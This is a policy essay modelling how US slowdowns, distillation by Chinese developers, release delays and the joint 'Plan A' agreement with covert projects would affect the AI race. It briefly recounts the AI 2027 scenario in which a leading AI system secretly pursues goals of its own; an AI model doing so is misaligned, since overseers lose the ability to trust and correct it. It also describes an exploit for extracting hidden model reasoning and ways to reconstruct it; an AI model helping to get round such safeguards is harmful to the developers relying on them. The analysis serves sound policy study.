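The strike study partly supports both sides. A delay of a few years is long enough to negotiate in, if the countries are still willing to talk, but it is a weak threat against a government that would otherwise have to give up its project. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by RAND researchers that halting is essentially as bad for a state as being attacked, because it loses its programme either way. The modelled delays strengthen this objection. A state that halts gives up superintelligence for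 as long as the halt lasts, while a state that carries on and is attacked may lose only one to five years, so carrying on looks better if only AI progress counts. To deter such a state, the attacker would have to threaten something besides its compute, or offer it a joint halt that also removed the danger of losing the race.

Another criticism is that an attack might destroy less compute than the modeller assumes. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state can rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere, or spread it over many protected sites. The strike model already includes rebuilding, but dispersal and protection would reduce the share of compute destroyed, and the table of losses shows how much the results depend on that share staying near 90%. A reader defending MAIM replies in a comment that today's largest projects are exposed, and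 that states could agree to keep them exposed or threaten any project that tries to hide. Protecting a project would also take time. If it took a year that the developer would otherwise have spent on research, the would-be attacker would gain part of the delay it wanted without attacking.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it. Given that, Delaney puts the chance that China carries out effective sabotage, defined as delaying American AI by at least six months, at 60%. If it does, there is a 60% chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. This estimate is rough because the steps affect one another. For example, China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. Whether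 an attack causes a six-month delay also depends on its kind and timing. In the strike study, an early attack on chip production easily would, but an attack might not if it only destroys existing compute, if pooling largely offsets it, or if it comes at the very last moment.

#### When to attack

Because the delay shrinks so much with time, the attacker's gain depends largely on the red line, the step in AI development that would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest setting it at fully automated AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors without human help. The MIRI essay objects that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that progress after that point might be too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years between automated research and superintelligence.

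That may be enough time to launch an attack, but the timing is poor. If automated research leads to superintelligence within a year, the strike model's three-year limit applies as soon as a rival crosses the line, and the achievable delay falls towards six months while the attacker decides.

The attacker may not know how much time is left before superintelligence. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* gives two examples of governments misjudging a competitor's technology: the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 and the surprise over DeepSeek's cheap, capable models. An attacker that believed superintelligence was three years away when it was one year away would plan for a much longer delay than it would get. If it made the opposite mistake, it would start a war earlier than necessary but get a longer delay.

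Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to observe than a laboratory's research methods, and an attack at that stage would cause the longest delays in the model. But a government would have to threaten war over chip factories and data centres years before it had proof that they would lead to superintelligence. Respecting such a line would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, which Abecassis accepts.

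## When the leading country slows its own developers

Whether an American slowdown also slows China turns on how much Chinese progress depends on American work. If little of it does, Chinese developers keep their current pace, and a seven-month lead lets the United States give up seven months of progress before it falls behind. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put that lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

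Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that some experts now compare Chinese AI to a water-skier behind a speedboat. The skier can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it, and slows down when the boat does. If these experts are right, an American slowdown would shrink the US lead much less than Amodei fears.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings, one with an American slowdown and one without. In September 2027, the leading American company finds signs that its best AI system is pursuing goals of its own. A memo about this leaks in October, and the company has to decide whether to keep using the system. A Chinese project is about two months behind. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using the system, largely because it fears China will catch up. In the "slowdown" ending, it shuts the system down and goes back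 to weaker models whose reasoning people can read.

The Chinese project continues in both endings. It has relied heavily on American work, since Chinese spies stole an American model earlier in the year, but the slowdown ending does not show China slowing because there is less American work to copy. The American company recovers because the government gives it the chips of its domestic competitors, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from about 20% to 50%. At 13x annual growth in effective compute, this 2.5-fold increase is worth about four months, twice the lead that the company put at risk. The scenario is therefore weak evidence that a country can slow down without losing its lead, because it combines the slowdown with a large increase in the leader's compute.

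### What China gains by following

ChinaTalk published the most direct attempt to answer the question in December 2026. It starts from the average Chinese lag of about seven months and estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't learn from American ones. It calls this gain "drafting", after the way cyclists save effort by riding behind others. By its estimate, most of the gain comes from distillation. The rest comes from stolen secrets, techniques that American companies have already shown to work, and training materials that get cheaper with time. For example, reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which models learn by trial and error, may cost far less after a few months.

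The estimate builds on one by IFP, which is also the source of the earlier figure of 13 months for a 16-fold compute advantage. IFP derives that figure from the historical relationship between compute and capability, and counts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It then estimates that distillation lets Chinese companies recover 6.5 of the 13 months. 80,000 Hours equates this gain to giving them four times as many chips. The two figures are consistent, since four times as many chips would cut a 16-fold disadvantage to fourfold and halve the lead in months.

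The estimated effect of drafting depends a good deal on the compute ratio and also on the measured lag. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), a Forethought paper, puts the American compute advantage at nine to one. At 13x growth, that gives a lead of only about ten months, so drafting would account for about three. ChinaTalk believes the true gap is two months wider than release dates suggest, but doesn't include those two months in its figure of 13 to 14 months. If the true gap is nine months and compute alone would produce 13, drafting accounts for four months rather than six and a half.

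IFP based the size of the distillation gain partly on DeepSeek's experiments. Hindustan Times reports that in one experiment of this type, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. This large improvement came from a small model copying a much stronger one in a single subject, so converting it into months of lead between two countries' best models takes a lot of judgement.

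Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. IFP's figures also imply a doubling, but the article that quotes Khan puts the present gap at three to six months, so his estimate implies that distillation saves China slightly less than that. The estimates all imply that China gains substantially, but they differ on whether the gain is closer to three months or seven.

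### A model of the gap

A simple model shows what drafting implies for an American slowdown. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the published studies. Let the leader normally make one year of progress per year, and let the rival's rate of progress be

r = a + λ × g,

where a is the rate that the rival could manage alone, g is the gap between the two, in years of progress at the leader's normal pace, and λ is the strength of drafting. The further behind the rival is, the more it has to copy and the faster it moves.

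Suppose the rival alone would progress at half the leader's normal rate, so a is 0.5. For the gap to hold steady at seven months, drafting has to supply the other half, which makes λ about 0.86. If the leader then slows to 0.7 of its normal rate, the rival starts to close the gap, but this leaves it less to copy, so its own rate falls until it is also 0.7. The gap settles at 2.8 months of progress at the old pace, which takes the slower rival four calendar months to cover, so the leader's lead has fallen from seven months to four. If the leader slows to less than 0.5, however, the rival is faster even without drafting and eventually overtakes it.

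If λ is zero, the leader's actions don't affect the rival's rate. A rival that has kept up without drafting must already be progressing at a rate of 1, so the leader will eventually lose its lead under any lasting slowdown. The table shows the outcome for different values of a, with λ chosen each time to reproduce the current seven-month gap.

| Rival's rate alone | Leader slows to 0.9 | Leader slows to 0.7 | Leader slows to 0.4 | Leader stops |
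|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no drafting) | Rival overtakes after 70 months | Rival overtakes after 23 months | Rival overtakes after 12 months | Rival draws level after 7 months |
| 0.75 | Lead settles at 4.7 months | Rival overtakes after 50 months | Rival overtakes after 15 months | Rival draws level after 8 months |
| 0.5 | Lead settles at 6.2 months | Lead settles at 4 months | Rival overtakes after 25 months | Rival draws level after 10 months |
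| 0.25 | Lead settles at 6.7 months | Lead settles at 6 months | Lead settles at 3.5 months | Rival draws level after 13 months |

For a complete halt, the rival's dependence changes the answer by only six months, but it matters much more for a mild slowdown that lasts years. The rival also takes a long time to slow down. With a at 0.5, it takes about ten months to make half the adjustment, so a government that slowed its developers for half a year would see little of the effect.

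In this model, drafting raises the rival's speed. In IFP's estimate, it instead provides a fixed gain, equivalent to four times the chips, to a Chinese programme that already grows as fast as the American one. If drafting ended completely and a were 0.5, the gap in this model would widen from seven months to 13 after a year, which matches IFP's figure for a China without distillation. After that, the gap would keep widening in this model but stay at 13 months in IFP's.

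The two versions also give different results for a lasting slowdown. In the fixed-gain version, China's own work is 13 months behind and progresses at full speed, so if the leader slowed to 0.7 of full speed, China would overtake it after about 43 months. In the other version, with *a* at 0.5, China would never overtake the leader. Both versions fit ChinaTalk's estimate of the months that China gains, so choosing between them requires knowing how fast Chinese developers would improve their models if American progress stopped.

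tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, come close to asking for that number. They want to know what the gap would be if the United States slowed down, and they divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part and a part derived from the United States. In the second part they put distillation and purchased training environments, but also smuggled chips, spying, researchers returning from abroad and the help that Chinese developers get from using American models. Only some of these would dry up in a slowdown. A smuggled chip works just as well when American companies are standing still, and a returning researcher brings back years of experience. So even if most of China's capability came from the United States, China could still make fairly fast progress for some time after an American slowdown.

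### Limits on compute and on automated research

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American restriction. The first caps companies' compute or restricts their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. China would have less American progress to build on. Each step up in capability also takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last one, so a large cut in compute would slow progress less than its size suggests.

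By the formula that converts a compute ratio into a lead, American companies that gave up half their compute would lose just over three months of their lead, assuming 13x annual growth. Giving up three-quarters would lose them 6.5 months, about as much as the present lead. These estimates leave out any progress China would lose by having less to copy.

However, the formula assumes that American compute grows as fast after the cut as before it. If a cap holds the number of chips constant, the loss continues. With the illustrative values used earlier for how progress depends on compute (ζ = 0.6 and β = 0.8), a developer that permanently has half as many chips progresses at about 0.58 of its former rate. In the gap model with a at 0.5, the lead would then settle at two months instead of seven. A law that lets compute resume its growth from a lower level therefore reduces the lead much less than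 one that freezes compute, even if both begin with the same cut.

The longer the government waits to ban automated research, the more the ban slows the country's developers. In the earlier example of a developer whose algorithms improve five times as fast with AI help, removing that help cut overall progress to a third of its normal rate. A leader slowed that much would progress more slowly than even a heavily dependent rival with an a of 0.5, and the rival would overtake it after about 19 months if the rival's rate stayed the same. If Chinese developers were automating their research at the time, their a would be rising, and they would overtake sooner.

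Most proposals are milder than a ban. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. IFP responded that the word "pacing" is vague, and proposed a narrower version. The government would identify the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks, and encourage any company that crossed that threshold to move chips and staff to safety research or to serving customers. AI might still improve much faster under this policy than it does today. American companies would keep their chips, so they could move them back if China got too close.

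A cap on American companies' compute could help China by putting more pressure on export controls, an effect that neither ChinaTalk's published summary nor the gap model covers. 80,000 Hours points out that a chip that doesn't go to China now goes to another buyer, usually an American one, because American companies can't get enough of them. If the government capped those companies' purchases, Nvidia would have unsold chips and a much stronger reason to lobby for selling them to China. 80,000 Hours already expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. American limits on compute would therefore need export controls that can withstand more pressure than they face now.

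### Holding back releases

The second restriction makes companies wait longer before releasing a model so that they can test it, but it doesn't slow the growth of capability inside the company. ChinaTalk expects it to preserve, and perhaps widen, the true gap, which is between the best models each country has built. If drafting saves China about six months and American companies hold their models for six extra months, Chinese developers lose about six months of fresh models to learn from.

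The gap model gives the same result if Chinese developers can copy only released models. With a = 0.5 and an extra six-month release delay, the gap between the best American model on sale and the best Chinese one narrows from seven months to about two over the first six months, then returns to seven as Chinese progress slows. The gap between the best models the two countries have built, released or not, grows from seven months to 13. If the leader also slowed to 0.7, that second gap would end up at ten months, four from the slowdown and six from the delay. ChinaTalk also suggests combining the two policies.

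Without drafting, the same delay leaves the true gap at seven months but permanently reduces the public gap to one month. The policy then does not reduce American capability, but American customers would choose between American and Chinese models of nearly the same quality. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue from release delays, though not all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

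How much the gap widens depends on how well companies keep secrets. A release delay stops Chinese developers from querying a model, but it doesn't stop spies from stealing it or employees from talking about it. Rivals can also learn a lot from an announcement alone. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first showed it was possible. Several companies built reasoning models after OpenAI released the first one, and a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with little public information. A company that described its unreleased model to investors would give away some of the information the delay was meant to protect.

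*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a related policy, in which a developer keeps a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. This delays only people who have no other way to get a similar capability. The model gives each group a constant chance per year of finding a substitute, whether by theft, distillation, independent development or a competitor's release. In the baseline, well-funded adversaries such as state agencies take 1.05 years on average to find one, while defenders such as small security teams take 1.43. After a year, 61% of the adversaries have a substitute but only 50% of the defenders do, so releasing the weights would add more to what the defenders can do.

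These rates are assumptions, and Commey doesn't conclude that developers should publish their models. Publication also helps petty criminals, who have few substitutes, and developers can't take back a model once others have copied it. Each of the four policies in the paper, from tight control to nearly unrestricted release, is best for some values of the inputs. The chances of finding a substitute through separate routes add up, so how much a state can slow a rival by closing one route depends on that route's share of the total. If distillation supplied half of an adversary's chance of finding a substitute, closing that route would double the average wait from 1.05 years to 2.1. If it supplied a tenth, closing it would add only about six weeks.

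### How much Chinese developers copy

American companies have disclosed a large amount of distillation. The first campaigns that Anthropic reported, in February 2026, involved over 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges with its models, according to Senate testimony by Toner (2026). About 13 million of those exchanges came from MiniMax, which focused on coding. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba collected 151 million of them, targeting software engineering and other long tasks.

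Distillation has also become more valuable because American companies now make much of their progress with reinforcement learning. Hindustan Times reports that they spend more than half their compute on it and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. This is inefficient because a model may try a problem many times before it finds a solution. A rival developer can train on the solutions and skip most of those attempts. Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT.

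Distillation is common outside the leading developers too. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, and found that distillation had spread from universities into industry. But much of this work produces small models that are cheap to run in a factory. Such work is poor evidence about the frontier, because distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities and doesn't remove the need for advanced chips.

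Message counts are a poor measure of how much the copying helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looks at what three Chinese companies did in the first disclosed campaigns and finds the likely impact "very mixed". Copying in the right area can greatly improve a model, but most distillation is routine work in which a developer uses another company's model to clean up its own training data. Several models would do this almost as well. However, the Chinese companies may have used American models in ways that nobody detected.

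The June 2026 essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* goes further. It accepts that outputs from leading models give a new model a good start in learning to reason, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress or that Chinese companies would slow down much without them. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the company also denied that distillation explained the model's performance and credited changes to the architecture. Moonshot would have reason to say this even if it were false, but Chinese companies clearly can innovate. DeepSeek's efficiency with limited chips is the usual example, and more than half of the researchers who present at NeurIPS, the main AI conference, are of Chinese origin, though many work in other countries.

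If the sceptics are right, a is close to 1 and the first row of the table applies. IFP's compute calculation counts against them, because the 13 months expected from the chips is well above the six or seven observed. Better Chinese algorithms could explain the difference, but ChinaTalk doubts that companies with fewer chips to experiment on find better algorithms than those with more. A smaller American compute advantage could also explain much of it, so the sceptics' position looks stronger if that advantage is nine to one than if it is 16 to one.

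### Cutting off the copying

Anthropic and OpenAI have stepped up their efforts against distillation since August 2026, when an exploit came to light that gave Chinese companies access to the reasoning American models produce before they answer. Both developers now hide this reasoning, use automatic filters to detect attempts to extract it, and check any reasoning that a customer's software sends back to them. Anthropic also charges for requests that its models refuse as suspected distillation. These measures may cost Anthropic about 5 to 7% of its revenue.

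Anthropic says early evidence suggests that the amount of data harvested has fallen by 90 to 99%. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but in only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones.

Neither number measures how much Chinese progress has slowed. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects, so if a campaign learned to avoid detection, harvesting would appear to have fallen. The five firms collected 180 million messages, so even a real cut of 99% would leave 1.8 million over a similar period, and DeepSeek's experiment needed only 800,000 examples. The remaining messages would be less useful without the reasoning, though. OpenAI's figure comes from an internal test and covers only the recovery of hidden reasoning.

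Chinese developers can also learn from a model whose reasoning is hidden. When the model writes software, customers still see the code and the sequence of actions that produced it. A Chinese company can run the code and train on what works, so hiding the reasoning protects mathematical answers better than programming. ChinaTalk also cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved dramatically when they trained on the reconstructions. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' questions and answers as training data.

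RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, and that the government might need broader tools. The Trump administration has threatened sanctions. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique, and they made no firm commitments about it.

The best sign that the safeguards work comes from the Chinese companies. Zhipu, also called Z.AI, missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the safeguards were part of the reason, and reports that they had also slowed Moonshot. These accounts are anonymous and describe delays of weeks or months, and the new American rule on overseas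 data centres took effect in the same month. Zhipu meanwhile released GLM-5.4, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, expects distillation safeguards to take effect sooner than limits on compute. This is because companies use copied outputs mainly in post-training, the later stage in which they refine a model for particular tasks. Limits on compute affect the long initial training runs behind each new flagship. If he is right, an American release delay would first weaken updates to existing Chinese models, and the home-grown part of Chinese progress depends largely on how many chips China can get for the initial runs.

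Chinese developers would also keep what they have already copied. CNAS (2026) argues that each generation of American models they distil gives Chinese AI lasting gains, and notes MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. A model good enough to speed up research raises *a* permanently, even if its developer never copies another model. Ending distillation early would therefore limit Chinese progress more than ending it just before a slowdown.

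### How much slowing the lead allows

Some safety rules cost so little that how they are drafted hardly matters. Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that testing a model for dangerous capabilities costs perhaps $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a future leading model. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delay would raise the total to around 1% of the training cost. Outside audits and tracking the location of chips might add another 1%. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold American advantage in compute to 9.8-fold. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so the United States would lose three to six days of its lead.

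He also considers a case with ten rules, each costing ten times as much as he expects. Ten costs of 10% would reduce a tenfold advantage to just under fourfold, a loss of five to ten months by the same conversion. That could eliminate the entire current lead. His estimate covers disclosure and testing laws, not a deliberate slowdown. He argues that it's also uncertain whether safety rules would shrink or extend the lead, because some make it harder to steal models or smuggle chips. He thinks selling China the best American chips would be a much larger mistake, since it would cut the American advantage in newly added compute from 10 to 30 times down to about two times.

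Parrack reaches a similar conclusion about much stronger measures, arguing that pacing might slow the United States little or not at all overall. In Parrack's view, the country's real advantage is having nine times China's compute rather than a few months' lead in research. That advantage should become more valuable as AI improves, since chips can then run more automated researchers and more experiments. Like RAND, Parrack adds that more chips mean more AI workers in the rest of the economy.

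Parrack considers ways this could fail. China might pool its chips while American companies stay separate, as in *AI 2027*. Export controls might fail during the slowdown. The United States might also misjudge the gap and lose its lead. Spare chips offer some protection against a misjudgement, because American companies could use them to speed up again. But if a slowdown to 0.7 had reduced the gap to 2.8 months of progress in the model with *a* = 0.5, the leader would need about ten months at full speed to regain half of what it had lost.

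Other researchers have concentrated on how the United States could slow its companies. ChinaTalk mentions Parrack, the AI Futures Project, and Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, but found that nobody had combined such proposals with estimates of how much China drafts. It concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without waiting for an agreement with China.

An American government might not act on that conclusion. Several people in Washington told Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, that the United States should first use stricter export controls and anti-distillation measures to get further ahead, then slow down once it had a comfortable lead. When she asked how large that lead should be, nobody had a clear answer. Qian suspects that no lead would feel large enough to officials, because they also worry about Chinese strengths that have little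 to do with the best models.

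## Joint limits and the project that cheats

A joint cap removes the main risk of one-sided restraint, that China keeps going while American developers wait. If both governments hold their companies to the same limit, the American lead over Alibaba or DeepSeek matters much less. The main concern becomes a covert project run by a government that signed the agreement but kept some chips out of it. A modeller has to estimate how many chips the government could hide, and whether the project could reach superintelligence while the agreement was still in force.

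The most detailed model of this kind is Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026). In it, the United States and China agree to slow down together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of *AI 2040*'s six authors, report that the group gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

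### How Plan A slows both countries

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the main steps. Its writer, Scott Alexander, contributed some of the scenario's text, so this is a sympathetic account. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones. Most of these are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and manufacturers' customer records help to trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The governments then move the chips into licensed data centres that both sides inspect.

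Companies keep training new models under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI matches the best human experts, and use that AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe. China is behind, so it has a reason to accept a deal that turns a likely defeat into a tie. The United States deliberately gives up its lead. Kokotajlo wants other companies and countries to catch up because he thinks it would be dangerous for a few companies or one government to control the best AI.

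Plan A is designed to get most AI progress from adding chips and to hold back better algorithms. Companies must publish how they train their models and what they do in their research clusters, and can keep only the trained weights private. They then have less reason to pay for finding new methods, because competitors can copy them at once. Regulators also restrict algorithmic research directly.

This preference exists because a covert project can use a published algorithm but can't copy a data centre. In the scenario, licensed developers have 100 million H100e for research and a covert project has 500,000. In the table, effective compute is chips multiplied by software efficiency, which starts at 1, and every new algorithm is assumed to reach the covert project immediately.

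| Source of a hundredfold gain by licensed developers | Their effective compute | The covert project's | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 100 million | 0.5 million | 200 |
| Chips only | 10 billion | 0.5 million | 20,000 |
| Chips and algorithms, tenfold each | 10 billion | 5 million | 2,000 |
| Algorithms only | 10 billion | 50 million | 200 |

Licensed developers make the same progress in the last three rows, but the covert project ends up a hundred times stronger if that progress comes from algorithms than if it comes from chips.

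### How fast a covert project would go

The AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, according to Astral Codex Ten. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement worked out that, in the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the covert project reaches expert-level AI in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. The reader was baffled by the delay, because the deal takes full effect in early 2030, when an open race would have needed only about another year. The scenario also assumes that covert projects can see virtually all the algorithms discovered under the deal.

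One author replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has very little of it. The branch gives the project about 500,000 H100e. The world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and about half of that goes to AI research, so the project has about 1/200 as much compute as AI research uses worldwide.

Applying the formula for compute cuts to that 200-fold shortage assumes that every further tenfold cut has the same effect as the first, which slows progress by a factor of about 6. Under that assumption, a year's work would take about 62 years, with an 80% interval of 18 to 120 years.

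This interval is much too wide to plan a treaty around, and it isn't trustworthy either. The formula assumes a constant elasticity, which was already doubtful for a tenfold cut. A project with a two-hundredth of the chips might be unable to run some important experiments at all, which would make it slower than the formula implies. But the formula also assumes that a developer finds all its own algorithms, while this project gets most of them from others, which would make it faster. Nobody has estimated the net effect of these two errors at such a small scale.

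The ratio of 200 also compares one project with the whole world. In *AI 2027*, the largest American company has 15 to 20% of world compute. If it had that share of 200 million H100e and used half for research, its research compute would be 15 to 20 million H100e, or 30 to 40 times what the covert project has. The formula then gives a slowdown factor of 14 to 18, so a year's work would take the covert project 14 to 18 years. This is close to the scenario's dates, but partly by luck, because the formula holds the baseline developer's compute fixed, whereas compute keeps growing in the open race.

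The start date of the deal matters as much as the ratio. With a slowdown factor of 14, a covert project that is a year from superintelligence at full speed would take 14 years to get there, and one that is two months away would take a little over two years. In a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, an author says that covert projects are much more worrying if the deal begins once AI is already speeding up AI research. Plan A begins a year before AI could have automated all coding. The author thinks the prospects look very good then, and even better if the deal starts earlier.

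An agreement that lasts until 2040 would end only about four years before the covert project succeeds. Alexander doubts that the agreement could safely last much longer. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before they lapsed, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

### How many chips could go missing

The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects, quoted in the same discussion, gives the range behind the estimate. If the United States enforces the deal competently and China starts preparing a year in advance, China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. With 200 million H100e in the world, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The median when Plan A came out was 1.5 million, three times the stock in the branch where China cheats. An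 author points out that the median is the figure before any detection.

With the same exponent as before, a project with 1.5 million H100e would be 2.4 times as fast as one with 500,000. A wait of 14 years would shrink to six, which is shorter than the planned delay. At 2.8 million, the wait would be under four years. A larger hoard is also easier to find, which makes these cases less likely. Still, the claim that the wait would exceed a decade depends on the covert project's small size as well as its pace.

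The 98.5% figure could imply either of two sizes for the cheating project, which differ by a factor of almost seven, because Alexander applies it both to existing chips in general and to China's. The missing 1.5% is 3 million H100e if it is a share of the world's chips, but 450,000 if it is a share of China's and China has 15% of the world total. The smaller number is close to the figure in the branch.

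The smuggling study described earlier, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), gives some evidence on how well outsiders can trace chips today. Of the 660,000 H100e in its middle estimate, about 360,000 appear in no indictment or press report. That was nearly 2% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, so the untraced share was slightly larger than Plan A allows for.

This comparison is a little unfair to Plan A. Those investigators had no help from the Chinese government and no right to inspect anything. The smuggled chips will also matter less with time, since 660,000 H100e would be only 0.3% of the world's stock in 2029. Another reason for optimism, from Rodriguez and Cox, is that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. However, companies chose those sites when they had no treaty to evade, so the figure is weaker evidence of what a state that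 wants to cheat would do.

Inspecting the declared data centres is a separate and probably easier problem. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verifying compliance with AI rules in data centres appears possible within a few years, given serious effort. One scheme would need specialised verification hardware in each data centre and a shared data centre that both sides trust to run checks without exposing secrets. The AI Futures Project expects the first hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

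War on the Rocks presents a more doubtful view, because solving one verification problem can make another worse. Closer inspection gives each side more confidence but may expose valuable secrets. If the two governments limit inspection to protect those secrets, some uncertainty remains, and domestic opponents of the deal can use it to demand more inspection. AI analysis helps inspectors catch more cheating, but it also lets them infer more about things they weren't meant to learn.

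Plan A says a covert project of 500,000 H100e would very likely be found eventually. Its claim about 2040 is more confident: by then, it expects reliable lie detectors and better verification to make people very confident that no such project exists. That confidence depends on technology that nobody has yet built. *Additional research for Plan A* says the AI Futures Project team had different intuitions about covert projects and still has substantial uncertainty.

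### A much more efficient algorithm

Plan A's defence against cheating fails if superintelligence stops needing many chips. A critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks this will probably happen. If researchers can still communicate freely, somebody may publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, and limits on giant data centres would then be useless.

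Physics doesn't obviously rule this out. Another reader points out that, on one estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of a thousand trillion operations a second. An H100 does at least that many. If the estimate is right and somebody found an algorithm as efficient as the brain, the covert project could run the equivalent of half a million people on its 500,000 H100e. That much compute is about a quarter of all the compute China owned at the end of 2025.

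Ordinary improvements in software would make up for the covert project's 200-fold shortage of chips without any single breakthrough. This would take 4.8 years if efficiency rose threefold a year, and 2.3 years if it rose tenfold. The project could then train whatever the world's entire research compute could have trained when the deal began. To prevent this for ten years, the deal would have to hold software progress below about 1.7x a year.

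That is a demanding target. One sceptic in the discussion doubts that regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. In his example, an American regulator with 200 staff tries to work out whether an Indian company has left something important out of a published paper. By the time the regulator makes progress, other companies have copied the method and the president is busy with a dozen other disputes. If he is right, regulation could cut a threefold annual gain to about 1.7x, which is just about slow enough. It could cut a tenfold gain only to 3.2x, and the covert project would then make up for its missing chips in less than five years.

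In reply to the critic, a supporter of Plan A estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, many published improvements would be of little use to a project with few chips. The estimates of software progress given earlier also suggest that scale matters, with gains of 1.5x a year for small models and 2.5x for the largest. At 1.5x a year, making up for a 200-fold shortage would take 13 years. But those estimates compare models much smaller than 500,000 H100e could train, so they may understate what a covert project could use.

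The covert project might also speed itself up. Forethought points out that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments need, so a project that began with automated researchers would be less and less limited by how many experiments it could run. This is another reason to start the deal early, before either country has automated researchers to hide.

Alexander accepts a weaker version of the objection. He thinks an agreement between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible once academic-grade hardware can train dangerous AI, and he expects this to happen eventually. Plan A is meant to be completed before then.

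### Whether publication helps the cheat

The critic would also stop researchers from publishing and require a security clearance to work with advanced methods. Plan A does almost the opposite, and the cheating project benefits from every published paper. Plan A responds that publication discourages investment in algorithms, and calls this effect "a feature, not a bug".

It isn't clear how strong this effect would be. A company that invents a method can still profit from being the first to use it. Publishing may even attract talent. In their early years, DeepMind and OpenAI let researchers publish partly to recruit them. According to a participant in the discussion, Romeo Dean, one of the authors, found this argument compelling when he heard it on a podcast. He conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. Plan A therefore depends on regulators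 succeeding at a task the sceptic thinks they would do badly.

Secrecy would do little to stop a government from using a dangerous algorithm once it was discovered. Under the critic's proposal, American and Chinese officials would sit in each other's laboratories, so both governments would learn of a very efficient algorithm even if the public didn't. Either could then run it in secret on the chips it had kept back. Asked how the deal would survive this, the critic answered that the main benefit of secrecy is delay, and that the discovery would be very bad news either way.

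### Limiting compute instead

Favouring chips over algorithms, as Plan A does, makes cheating harder but a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Tom Davidson calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because developers could quickly use them to race if the deal broke down. Kokotajlo says developers might then have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when they stopped. To limit this danger, each country would build its new data centres where the other can destroy them, so that a collapse would return both to roughly the compute they had before the deal.

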